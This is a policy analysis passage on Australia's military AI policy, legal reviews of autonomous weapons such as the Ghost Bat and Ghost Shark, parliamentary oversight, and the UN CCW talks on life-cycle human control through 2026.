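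### Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark

The Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft that Boeing developed in Australia as the Loyal Wingman, shot down a target drone with a missile in a trial in late 2025. According to Boeing, the crew of an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed surveillance and command aircraft, authorised the shot. In the policy's terms, that is a human in the loop. But the trial involved one known target on a test range, so it doesn't show what the Air Force would allow if several enemy aircraft approached during radio jamming.

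The Ghost Shark is a large uncrewed submarine that the government wants for surveillance and strikes. The Strategist includes it in the A$94 billion to A$130 billion that Australia has allocated to undersea warfare. Neither that article nor the 2026 policy specifies who would authorise an attack by a Ghost Shark. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so a person could approve each attack only if the submarine came near the surface or put up an antenna, and either might reveal its position. Defence could accept that risk, restrict the submarine to surveillance, or authorise attacks in advance within limits on area, time and target. Authorising attacks in advance would raise the same questions as the uncrewed boat.

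Public statements about uncrewed systems as a whole tend to be about accountability. Defence officials Paul Robards and Andrew Seedhouse both stressed to Defence Connect that people must remain accountable for decisions and their outcomes. *From hardware to algorithms* (Veñegas, 2026) introduces a podcast with the two men in similar terms. A commander can be accountable for an attack she did not foresee, so their assurances do not show whether a person approves each attack.

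Defence Connect adds, without quoting an official, that uncrewed systems work within precise parameters set by commanders, and compares them with cruise missiles, which people decide to launch. Both a Ghost Bat waiting for permission and a submarine attacking on its own inside a permitted area would be working within such parameters. But the comparison with cruise missiles fits only the Ghost Bat, because a person has normally chosen a cruise missile's target before launch.

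Australia has a military reason to be clearer. The Strategist's article points out that a Chinese naval commander who detects a Ghost Shark during a crisis can't easily tell whether it is there for conventional defence or to track nuclear-armed submarines. The article calls for Australia to declare which decisions it will never automate. But a very detailed promise could help an enemy. If Australia announced that a Ghost Shark must surface before it attacks, the enemy would know when to look for it. A promise that a person will approve every attack, without explaining how, would reveal much less.

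### What has followed the policy

Within days of the policy's release, Assaad and Goussac (2026) judged in *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* that the policy drew on those of Australia's closest allies but read "more like a statement of intent". Zena Assaad is an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, and Netta Goussac studies military AI for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Cove cites their article for the view that the policy has little detail on implementation.

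The policy's text supports its critics on testing and resources. It calls for "robust Test and Evaluation" but gives no method or pass mark and doesn't require anyone other than the developer to do the testing. It contains no budget, staff numbers or deadlines, and Defence is to adjust its existing arrangements or establish new ones "as needed". An eleven-page policy that applies to both payroll software and missiles could hardly contain a test plan for either, but that justifies the omission only if more detailed guidance follows.

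The Australian Department of Defence does not appear to have published guidance for commanders on applying its AI policy. In April 2026 the policy was the only resource listed on the department's AI web page. The Cove later reported that the ADF's doctrine on targeting and the law of armed conflict, where a commander would look for such guidance, was still under review. Internal instructions may exist, since the policy gives the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre the job of developing ways to monitor compliance.

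Adoption has moved faster. iTnews' *Defence declares "absolute acceleration" in its AI adoption* reports that Chris Crozier, Defence's chief AI officer, told a parliamentary committee that the pace had risen sharply in his first three months in the job. He had taken part in interviews with more than 60 people working on AI in Defence, and said the department now had a comprehensive portfolio of that work. The testimony iTnews reported included no new guidance on control. The portfolio is still a necessary start, because Defence has to know which systems it has before it can name Accountable Officers for them.

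The Australian Army Journal's 2026 special issue, *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, covers many of the subjects that the policy treats briefly. The editors of its twelve articles, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, include one of the policy's first critics. Manoj Harjani writes on testing, Copeland on legal review through the life cycle, Rain Liivoja on the predictability of autonomous weapons, and Goussac and Vincent Boulanin on procurement. SIPRI's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* argues that procurement can put responsible AI into practice only if states deliberately organise it to do so. The journal is a forum for professional debate, and none of this work binds project teams.

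In their introduction, Assaad and her co-editors write that AI may alter the "choice architecture" of military decisions, meaning which options a commander sees, how the screen presents them and how long she has to choose. An engineer who sets the drone's screen to show three targets instead of ten is therefore influencing the attack. The policy makes the engineer accountable for this in principle, but it will appear in the handover record only if someone recognises it as a risk.

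The editors also point to systems that Australia develops with its AUKUS partners, for which the countries have to divide responsibility. If British engineers design the screen, American engineers train the software and an Australian officer accepts the result, then under the policy she can hold only her Australian colleagues to account.

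## What Parliament and the public can check

People outside Defence can read Australia's commitments on legal review, but not the reviews themselves. A senator or journalist who wants to know whether Defence lawyers examined a particular drone has to rely on indirect evidence and on the few institutions that can ask Defence for more information.

### What Defence publishes and what it withholds

Anyone can read these:

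- Article 36, and the fact that Australia has joined the Protocol that contains it
- the two Geneva papers, on the review process (2018) and the system of control (2019)
- Defence's AI policy of March 2026
- a few lines of the 2020 instruction, and the list of treaties that reviewers consult
- Defence's evidence to parliamentary committees

The 2018 paper describes the review procedure, and *Australia and Lethal Autonomous Weaponry* (2024), the Australian Human Rights Commission's submission to a parliamentary inquiry, summarises it. The Chief of the Defence Force has directed that all new and modified weapons be reviewed before operational use. Reviews may have one stage or several. Reviewers record the weapon's technical details and normal use, and apply the legal tests.

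Outsiders can find out what questions the lawyers ask when they review a weapon, but not what they conclude. Defence does not publish the review reports, the conditions that reviewers set, the test data they relied on or the number of reviews they complete each year.

Defence does not appear to have explained this secrecy at any length. The usual reason, national security, is a strong one for withholding test data, because an enemy who learned that a drone recognises tanks poorly through smoke would use smoke to hide them. The conditions a reviewer sets can reveal the same weakness. Australia's freedom of information law also allows departments to withhold legal advice such as a review, and lawyers might write less frankly if they expected publication. Some test results may be a manufacturer's commercial secrets.

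These reasons do not seem to apply to a yearly count of reviews and their outcomes. The Dutch statement that very few weapons pass without conditions does not identify any weapon, yet it is better evidence of a strict process than anything Australia has published. Refusals could be rare because project teams withdraw doubtful weapons early, but ten years without a single refusal or condition would be a bad sign.

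Defence has its own reason to publish more. Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) quotes Defence as saying that public trust in military AI is "critical". The article also reports that the ADF plans to leave "the final button press" to people, but the policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Readers who rely on the press may believe that Defence has promised more than it has.

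### The 2015 Senate report

On 25 June 2015 the Senate's Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade References Committee reported on the ADF's use of unmanned platforms, mostly drones. Computerworld's *Report advocates Defence drone PR offensive* (2015) led with the committee's advice that Defence improve its public communications. The committee also supported buying armed drones but was more cautious about weapons that choose their own targets.

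The Parliament of Australia's *Conclusion*, the final chapter of a Senate committee's report, states that the committee was "not convinced" that existing law and arms control agreements should be the only rules for autonomous weapons. The senators accepted that software might one day show more restraint than a stressed pilot, but they wanted appropriate regulation until there was enough evidence that such weapons could adhere rigidly to the law. They thought a new CCW protocol was the most likely form for international rules. They recommended that the government support international efforts towards a regulatory regime, and that the ADF review its policies after the next Defence White Paper. They also wanted a public policy statement on armed drones, with "appropriate transparency measures" balanced against the ADF's operational needs.

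The government's formal reply is hard to trace, so its later conduct is the better guide. According to the Australian Human Rights Commission, Julie Bishop, then foreign minister, wrote in 2018 that it would be "premature to support a pre-emptive ban". This didn't contradict the senators, who had asked for regulation and not specifically a ban, but it did little to advance their recommendation. In November 2023 Australia voted for a UN resolution that stressed the urgent need to address concerns about autonomous weapons. Defence released its AI policy almost eleven years after the committee reported, and it is unclear whether the committee's advice influenced it.

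Rear Admiral Peter Quinn told the senators at the inquiry that Australian unmanned systems keep a human in the loop, and that this would "remain the case" if the ADF later asked to arm them. His assurance is recorded in the Parliament of Australia's *Legal issues*, the chapter on the legal evidence. Four years later, in its paper on the system of control, Australia no longer insisted on a human in the loop. Quinn was probably thinking of remotely piloted drones, and an officer's evidence can't bind later governments. But a citizen who relied on his words would have learned of the change only by following working papers in Geneva.

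### Two inquiries into Defence's annual reports

The Defence subcommittee of Parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade examines Defence's annual reports. Its inquiry into the 2022–23 report took evidence on AI and autonomous weapons. Defence told the subcommittee that it reviews new and materially modified weapons "prior to acquisition and operational use", according to the Parliament of Australia chapter on the subject.

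That wording is stricter than Defence's other public commitments. The 2020 instruction requires a review before a weapon enters service. The Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, a chapter from a 2025 inquiry, quotes the government's 2024 investment programme as promising a review "prior to employment". If Defence bought a weapon, then reviewed it, and only then put it into service and used it, it would meet both of those commitments but not the one it gave Parliament, if that commitment is read literally.

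Defence may only have meant that reviews happen at several stages. Outsiders can still use the difference, because governments announce large purchases. In September 2025 ministers announced A$1.7 billion for a fleet of Ghost Sharks, which the later chapter describes as capable of striking targets. According to Defence's evidence, its lawyers should have reviewed that role before the purchase.

The Human Rights Commission told the inquiry that Article 36 reviews are a critical safeguard but "lack both transparency and accountability". Nobody can compel a state to conduct a review, and no state has to disclose the result, so the arrangement depends on good faith. The Commission also drew on a 2023 report by a British House of Lords committee, which had heard similar doubts about states' capacity to conduct reviews and about weapons that learn in service.

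The Commission wanted an informed human in the loop whenever Australian forces use an autonomous weapon, along with national regulation and an Australian definition of these weapons. It also asked the ADF to consult it, in a transparent process, when planning autonomous weapons and the mechanisms for reviewing them. This last proposal would probably improve outside checking the most, since the Commission could examine how reviews work even if Defence published none of them. Its staff would need security clearances and help from engineers.

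The submission also shows how little information outsiders have. The Commission couldn't tell whether the Ghost Shark would be a lethal autonomous weapon, because a media release described only "payloads" and "effects". It thought the Ghost Bat might be one, partly because Defence had named the aircraft after a bat that hunts and kills its prey. The name is poor evidence of how the aircraft selects targets, but the press releases gave little other information.

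The Commission complained that outsiders could not find out whether Australia had reviewed all its weapons, though it did not identify any that had gone unreviewed. Defence says it reviews every weapon, but this does not address the complaint.

The subcommittee, which reported in late 2024, agreed with Defence about the law, concluding that IHL, and Article 36 in particular, was adequate to deal with new technology. Rain Liivoja of the University of Queensland had told it that existing rules can in principle do so, although many may need fresh interpretation. He added that the state remains responsible even if no individual had the intent needed for a criminal conviction. The subcommittee's conclusion doesn't quite reverse the Senate committee's 2015 view, since a rule can apply to a weapon and still need a further treaty to supplement it.

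In its concluding comments, the subcommittee did not address the Commission's point about disclosure or say whether it had asked to see a review. It "strongly" urged Defence to keep meeting its Article 36 duty, but did not make this a numbered recommendation, so the government had nothing specific to accept or reject.

The next inquiry, into the 2023–24 annual report, returned to the subject. The Parliament of Australia's *Supporting Defence's mission to protect Australia and its national interests* (2026) announced the inquiry's report in January 2026. The committee wrote that it had received "limited evidence" of how Defence ensures that it complies with its international obligations, but was satisfied that the ADF does comply. By contrast, it declined to judge whether Defence was buying the right mix of drones, because it had not seen the full list of planned purchases.

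The chapter's most specific detail about reviews also came from outside Defence. RAND Australia, a research organisation, told the committee that the revised review guide has three parts, including the functional review.

In Recommendation 19, the committee asks the government to ensure that regulation of Defence's autonomous systems is "fit for purpose" and has "due regard" for IHL. The recommendation sets no deadline, gives nobody the job of checking and doesn't mention legal reviews, so a government could accept it without doing anything new. The AI policy that followed in March probably wasn't a response to the recommendation. The Australian Department of Defence gave it a 2025 copyright date and had probably drafted it before the committee reported.

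### Estimates, audits and requests for documents

Senators can also question Defence officials at estimates hearings, where they examine government spending. Hellyer and Shoebridge (2024), in *Reality Bites*, warn that officials' spoken answers are often partial and that carefully worded written questions tend to get better results. Written questions can fail too. Declassified Australia's *Killing by Algorithm* (2023) describes a written reply, given on behalf of the defence minister, Richard Marles, that avoided confirming whether Australian companies were exporting autonomous weapons technology and pointed out that states had no agreed definition.

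A Senate list of estimates topics from December 2025 includes the Ghost Shark contract. A senator could reasonably ask for the date of Ghost Shark's legal review, given what Defence told the joint committee about reviewing weapons before acquisition.

The Auditor-General, who audits government departments and reports to Parliament, can require them to hand over documents. She could list every new weapon that has entered service since 2020, ask for each one's legal review, and compare the date of the review with the date the weapon entered service. She could also check whether each condition in a review appears in the weapon's manual. These checks would test whether the system works as Defence describes it without requiring her to decide whether a weapon is lawful, but they would not test whether the lawyers judged well.

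Outsiders can also make freedom of information requests. One such request led the Australian Department of Defence to release the 2020 instruction as a file of 61 mostly blank pages. Defence deleted the missing text as irrelevant, not as secret, so a broader request might obtain more of it. A request for a legal review itself would almost certainly fail.

Brookes reported in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* that the government's first AI policy, launched in 2024, required agencies to publish annual statements on how they use AI but exempted Defence and the intelligence agencies. Even a general statement from Defence, without a list of weapons, would have given senators something to compare from one year to the next.

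No estimates hearing or audit appears to have examined an individual weapons review in public. Officials may have briefed members of Parliament in private, but outsiders would have no way to know what those briefings covered.

### Questions an outsider can ask

If a senator asks whether Defence reviews its weapons, officials will say yes, but they find it harder to answer in general terms when asked for a date, a number or a name. The documents in the table should exist if Defence follows its own rules, although it may keep some in a different form.

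| Question | Document that would answer it | Most promising route |
|---|---|---|
| How many reviews did Defence finish last year, and how many ended in refusal or conditions? | The reviewing directorate's database | Written question from a senator |
| Did lawyers review the Ghost Shark's strike role before the purchase announced in September 2025? | The review's title page and date, beside the purchase approval | Estimates hearing, then a written question |
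| Who is the Accountable Officer for the Ghost Bat, and when did that person take over? | The documented transfer of accountability | Written question |
| Which software version did the lawyers review, and which version is in service? | The review, beside the record of software releases | Audit |
| Did the tests cover the places where the force will use the weapon? | Test reports with error rates for each environment | Private committee hearing |
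| Have the reviewer's conditions reached the people who use the weapon? | The review, the manual and the rules of engagement | Audit or private hearing |
| Did Defence reopen the review after an incident? | The incident report and any later legal advice | Private hearing |

Defence could answer the first three questions without revealing any weapon's weakness, so a refusal would be hard to justify on security grounds. Answers about tests and conditions might reveal one, so a private hearing is more realistic for those questions. The committee would have to choose the weapon, since Defence would naturally offer its most thorough review. The committee could then read the review for that weapon and report only whether it existed, when the lawyers finished it and whether the unit's orders contained its conditions.

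## Life-cycle control in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Other states described human control as spread over a weapon's life before Australia did. When Australia presented its system of control in Geneva in March 2019, the Dutch had been using a similar idea for more than three years, and the United Kingdom, France and the United States had submitted papers on the subject the previous August. Later texts from the talks contain a lot of life-cycle language, but most of it could have come from any of these countries.

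### Earlier versions of the idea

The Dutch version dates from October 2015, when two Dutch government advisory bodies, one on international affairs and one on international law, published a joint report on autonomous weapons. In their terms, people are in the "wider loop" if they decide beforehand what kind of target to attack, with which weapon and in which area, and judge the likely harm to civilians, even if nobody can intervene after the launch. The wider loop therefore mostly concerns the planning of a particular attack, whereas Australia's chain begins much earlier, with government policy and the weapon's design.

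*Human Machine Touchpoints*, the British paper of August 2018, combined the two periods. UNODA lists its subject as human control over "weapon development and targeting cycles". A touchpoint is a point at which a person can influence what the weapon will do, for example by writing a requirement, certifying software or cancelling an attack. France and the United States each submitted a paper on "human-machine interaction in the development, deployment and use" of the technology. Australia submitted a paper on its Article 36 reviews at the same session, so its diplomats had access to the British, French and American papers seven months before they presented the system of control.

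The expert group's 2018 report also listed touchpoints: political direction before development, research and development, testing and certification, deployment (with training and command), use or abort, and assessment afterwards. Like Australia's system, the list starts with the government and ends with an evaluation.

Australia's 2019 paper added detail to this 2018 list, especially on the period just before an attack. It divided the list's single point for deployment into choosing the weapon for an operation, setting its limits and certifying the unit. It also described what one armed force actually does. Its boldest claim was that enough control at the earlier stages can make control at the moment of attack unnecessary. The Dutch advisers had already accepted that nobody need be able to intervene after a launch, but they relied on decisions made for that attack, not on work done years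 earlier.

In *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 criticised the British and Australian papers for folding the problem of autonomy into "a broad system of bureaucratic mechanisms" and merely asserting that the mechanisms worked. He feared that a commander could end up accountable on paper for a weapon that her institution had allowed so much freedom that nobody could reasonably call her responsible for the result. Australia's 2019 paper doesn't answer this objection, since it sets no limit on how much freedom an institution may authorise.

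### The 2019 guiding principles

In 2019 the expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's member states adopted that November. The principles are not legally binding, but every state in the talks accepted them. Ten of them date from 2018, when the group called them "possible" principles. Several refer to stages in a weapon's life, and the table shows the four most relevant to life-cycle control and legal review.

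| Principle | Subject | Words about stages | First agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b) | Human responsibility | "across the entire life cycle of the weapon system" | 2018 |
| (c) | Human-machine interaction | "at various stages of the life cycle of a weapon" | 2019 |
| (e) | Legal review | "in the study, development, acquisition, or adoption of a new weapon" | 2018 |
| (g) | Risk assessment | "design, development, testing and deployment cycle" | 2018 |

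Three of these phrases predate Australia's 2019 paper, so they cannot have come from it. Principle (e) mostly restates Article 36. Only principle (c) came after the paper, and it uses "human-machine interaction", the term in the French and American titles, instead of Australia's "control".

Principle (c) is also vague about when the interaction has to happen. The interaction "may take various forms", and states should consider the "operational context" when deciding how much they need. Moyes reads this as implying that some of it must happen when people can take account of where the weapon will operate. But he noted that "operational context" could mean a specific operation or simply that the force will use the weapon at sea. For the uncrewed boat, the first reading would require someone to study the strait and its traffic, while a line in the design papers written years earlier would satisfy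 the second.

The principle on legal review opens with "in accordance with States' obligations". Moyes pointed out that this wording ties the duty to Additional Protocol I and avoids implying that it binds all states as customary law, so states outside the protocol accepted no new duty. He thought principle (g) might do more, because it applies to "any weapons systems" and does not depend on a treaty. He assumed that a risk assessment would include checking whether a weapon was unlawful.

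Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that, in the debate behind the principles, states agreed that human-machine interaction could happen at various stages but not on the type and degree of control each stage required. Many states valued Article 36 reviews. The European Union and the Netherlands wanted more transparency and sharing of good practice. Argentina circulated a questionnaire on national review procedures, which Reaching Critical Will lists among the session's papers. Austria objected that legal reviews might not be enough on their own and that procedures run at each state's discretion do not produce international standards.

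Australia also disagreed with most states about the word "control". Most delegations spoke of "human control", but Australia and the United States criticised the term as open to different and even contradictory interpretations. At American insistence, the group removed it as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report. Australia presented its own model as a "system of control" at the same meetings, which probably did not help the name catch on, since the majority wanted control over attacks and the Americans preferred "human judgement".

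### The group's reports from 2019 to 2023

The 2019 report went slightly further than the principles. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it concluded that human responsibility for the use of these weapons "can be exercised in various ways across the life-cycle". This wording lets states exercise responsibility at any stage, while principle (b) only requires them to consider it at every stage. The report's wording is much closer to Australia's position.

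The group finished its delayed 2020 session in April 2021 without agreeing on a substantive report, so the chair summarised possible points of agreement. One was the same sentence about the life cycle. Another was that states must ensure that a human operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context, including through constraints on the weapon. A state could accept both, but the second makes it harder to rely entirely on laboratory work. Later in 2021 the group again failed to agree on conclusions.

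The brief 2022 report restated that states are responsible for their wrongful acts, including those involving autonomous weapons, and that the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL. This duty to comply falls on people at the last stages of the life cycle, just before and during an attack. Digital Watch's summary of the report mentions neither the life cycle nor legal review.

The life-cycle wording returned in the 2023 report, which was the first to attach practical measures to it. States had to comply with IHL throughout the life cycle and were not to deploy a system that cannot comply with international law. They were also to limit the types of targets a system could engage and the duration and scope of its operation, and to train its operators. All of these measures have counterparts in Australia's nine stages, but any careful commander would also take them with a weapon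 that might hit the wrong target.

In March 2022 Australia submitted *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* with its allies Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2023 the same six states and Poland submitted *Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The 2022 text proposed a non-binding document, while the 2023 text was written as treaty articles but did not commit its sponsors to a treaty. Both started from existing international humanitarian law and treated legal review as one of the ways to apply it.

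The draft articles proposed limits on targets, duration and area like those in the group's 2023 report, so Australia may have influenced the report through them. However, the articles had seven sponsors, two of which had submitted papers on the subject before Australia did, so they are poor evidence of Australia's own influence. The joint proposals show only that Australia's views were acceptable to its allies.

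### The Political Declaration and the summits

Some of the same ideas appeared in texts on military AI in general. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. More than fifty states, including Australia, have endorsed the declaration, which is not legally binding. Under the declaration, endorsing states should take appropriate steps, "such as legal reviews", to make sure they use military AI consistently with international law. They should also test it for well-defined uses across its whole life cycle.

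For Australia, the declaration is weaker than Article 36 because it mentions legal review only as an example of a suitable step. But its scope is wider than that of the Geneva texts, which concern weapons that engage targets without an operator's intervention. The declaration's testing provisions would also cover software that only recommends targets, such as Israel's Lavender.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first was in The Hague in February 2023, where the United States launched its declaration. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a non-binding *Blueprint for Action*, and the third was in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The summits include companies and researchers as well as governments and can cover military uses of AI other than weapons, but they cannot make law.

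Australia's *Working paper* (2025), its general statement to that year's meeting of CCW members, mentions the summits in one sentence. It praises the Dutch chair's handling of the expert group but does not mention Australia's own system of control. The statement is only two pages long and is mostly about landmines, improvised bombs and reporting, so the omission may mean little. But Australia's contribution to the expert group a year earlier, which UNODA lists under August 2024, was a paper on its expert meetings about legal review. By then, Australia seems to have been promoting legal review more than the wider system of control it belongs to.

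### The draft text of December 2025

In 2023 the CCW's members told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drew up a "rolling text" from states' proposals, and the group revised it repeatedly. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, shows how far the idea of life-cycle control had developed. Its wording was provisional because no part would be agreed until the whole text was.

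One part of the draft applies "throughout the entire life cycle" of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Under it, states "should":

- conduct legal reviews during study, development, acquisition or adoption
- review modifications that significantly affect how the system identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects
- ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control across the lifecycle of LAWS"
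- make sure that people understand what the system can and can't do, through realistic testing and through training
- reduce bias, including bias in data
- reduce automation bias

The item on modifications goes further than the text of Article 36. It would cover a retrained recognition program, but not a change in the weapon's surroundings. It also refers only to IHL, whereas states would conduct the first review against all international law.

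The draft also encourages states to share their review practices voluntarily, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. This fits the expert meetings that Australia has convened, but the European Union and the Netherlands were already asking for such exchanges in 2019.

Another part of the draft sets out measures for human control. States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should ensure that the system can't significantly change its own mission, for example through machine learning during use. They should also ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

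People can put nearly all of these measures in place before a launch. The uncrewed boat could satisfy the last one with a timer that disarms its missiles after five days, even if nobody could contact it during that time. The draft was therefore compatible in substance with Australia's claim that no human need exercise control at the moment of attack. The boat would have more difficulty meeting the draft's ban on using a system whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, because its commander could anticipate roughly how many civilian vessels it would attack but not which ones.

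Seven of the nine stages in Australia's system have some counterpart in the draft. The other two, choosing which weapons go on an operation and certifying a unit before it leaves, have none. The draft covers the last stage only partly, because it calls for investigations of incidents that may have involved a violation, whereas Australia's system also evaluates attacks that went well.

The draft had already become softer on human control. According to Digital Watch, a version from November 2024 prohibited the use of systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025 such judgement and control was "needed", and states "should" ensure it. The draft also recommended, rather than required, that states carry out legal reviews, testing and training "in addition to their legal obligations". This wording is odd because every party to Additional Protocol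 I is already legally obliged to conduct legal reviews.

### What the group adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. Both dates make sense because the chair proposed on the evening of 4 September to "stop the clock" while delegates finished the text.

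The text on legal reviews seems to have become stronger. In December it used "should", but in an automatic United Nations transcript of that evening, Turkey's delegate listed paragraph 37, on legal reviews, among the paragraphs that use "must". The delegate spoke a few hours before the adoption, so the final wording could still have changed, but he or she described the paragraphs as agreed.

Turkey accepted the report only on conditions that would remove most of this added force. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it stated for the record that each state would conduct legal reviews "in accordance with its own obligations". It did not accept that the "must" paragraphs reflect customary law binding on all states. In its view, the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey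 also rejected any reading that would oblige states to share source code or training data. This could affect other countries, because Turkish companies export armed drones and a buyer's lawyers need evidence about the software they are reviewing.

The text became weaker on the life cycle. Presenting the report to a preparatory meeting the following week, In den Bosch said that it contained measures to reduce risk "at various stages of the life cycle". His remarks are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. But Human Rights Watch found that the final version had dropped its references to design and development. The December draft had required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account in "design, development, and use", so this requirement was presumably cut or changed. For a weapon like the uncrewed boat,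 design is the most important stage for a life-cycle text to cover.

Human Rights Watch also reports that the group cut the reference to ethical considerations, narrowed the text from all international law to IHL, and removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December draft contains none of those four words, so states must have added them during 2026 and later removed them. Australia's AI policy requires military AI to be reliable and traceable, so it goes further than the Geneva text on this point.

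Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria gave a similar account at the preparatory meeting without naming any states. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. It still called the remaining agreement on core elements no minor feat.

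The group also settled, for its own purposes, which weapons it was discussing. The December draft described systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. According to the chair, the final text covers systems based on what they are "capable of" doing, not the purpose for which they were designed. He also distinguished weapons sent against a specific group of targets that planners have identified, such as a particular enemy formation, from weapons that select their own targets within a class. The second kind remains covered. On this reading, the text would cover the uncrewed boat, which attacks any enemy warship it finds, but might not cover a missile sent against one known group of ships.

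### The November 2026 Review Conference

The matter then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva for five days from 16 November 2026. The expert group had recommended that the conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Most of the argument was about whether to begin negotiating a treaty.

Support for negotiations was broad. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour in September, including 70 of the CCW's voting members, a majority. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules quickly and that the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them. By October, according to the ICRC, 163 states had called for negotiating an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly. These figures measure different things, because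 a state can want an instrument without wanting it to be binding.

The majority could not decide the matter because the talks required consensus. Magnus Løvold, who writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an organisation that favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority backed a proposal early in the week to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its operative parts were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed.

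The expert group now has two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It can recommend that the instrument become a binding protocol, but any state can block the recommendation. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, and the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thorneycroft, both called the mandate a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu said the path to binding rules was still open. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate immediately. Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. That is plausible, since the states that refused the word "negotiate" will have the same veto in 2028.

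The dispute was over the form of a future instrument. Neither Løvold nor Anews reports any new wording on legal reviews or the life cycle, so the September elements are the best available guide to what states agree on. They will probably be the starting point for the next round, although the new mandate leaves the instrument's content almost entirely open.

Life-cycle control survived this process in weakened form partly because opponents of new rules can easily accept it. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia called human control an important element in complying with IHL, but wanted each state to decide on its specific forms and methods. Both Australia's nine stages and a much weaker national system would meet that requirement. Austria warned at the same meeting against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Austria and Russia can both accept the phrase "life cycle",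 so agreement on it can hide this difference.

### How much of this came from Australia

Researchers and critics have cited the 2019 paper, including Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, who summarise it, and Moyes, who argues against it. Its influence is much harder to find in the texts that states have agreed. Neither the guiding principles nor the December 2025 draft contains the term "system of control" or a sequence of nine stages. The nearest phrase in both is a "responsible chain" of command and control, which is ordinary military language.

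Similar wording is common, but it is weaker evidence that the drafters used the Australian paper. A phrase from 2018 can't have come from a paper of 2019. Later wording is stronger evidence if it matches parts of Australia's model that nobody else had proposed. The separate stages for choosing weapons for an operation and for certifying a unit are good candidates, because the 2018 list of touchpoints did not include them. They are also the only two stages with no counterpart in the December draft, which is roughly what one would expect if the drafters had worked from ideas already in common use and not from the Australian paper.

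The sentence in the 2019 report that people can exercise responsibility "across the life-cycle" is the most likely example of Australian influence. It appeared five months after Australia presented its paper, and Digital Watch's summary of the previous year's report has nothing equivalent. However, the British paper could also have inspired it. Australia may have had more influence than the documents show, because diplomats also persuade each other in informal conversations and closed meetings.

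The strongest evidence of Australian influence would be a change in another state's own procedure. The Geneva texts can't provide it, because a state can endorse life-cycle control without changing anything. The American requirement of appropriate human judgement, for example, was already in a 2017 directive. Showing that Australia had changed another country's practice would require a manual or directive from after March 2019 with a new step in it, and some sign of where the step came from. Armed forces publish few such documents, so one of them may have adopted the nine stages, or the name, for internal use without outsiders knowing.

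Australian influence on other countries' weapons reviews is most likely to be found among the eight governments that sent experts to Sydney in 2024, since they heard about Australian practice in detail. The functional review would be easier to trace than the system of control, because its eight elements are specific enough to recognise in another country's guide. Argentina's 2019 questionnaire could be adapted to look for this influence by also asking each state when it last changed its review procedure and why.

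## Whether distributed control can take the place of a ban

Most governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons do not object to legal reviews, testing or rules of engagement. They disagree with Australia about whether those controls are enough, or whether states also need a common rule banning some weapons.

### Australia's position since 2018

At a meeting of CCW members in November 2018, Australia called a ban on lethal autonomous weapons "premature at this stage". In *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2018), the Australian Government argued that states had no agreed definition of these weapons, had no broad understanding of how forces might use the technology, and disagreed about whether such weapons existed or ever would. It also argued that autonomy could help to avoid civilian casualties, and it wanted the expert group to spend more time on that. Its *Australian Statement*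 (2018) had already suggested in April that the technology could make weapons more precise and help commanders meet their legal duties.

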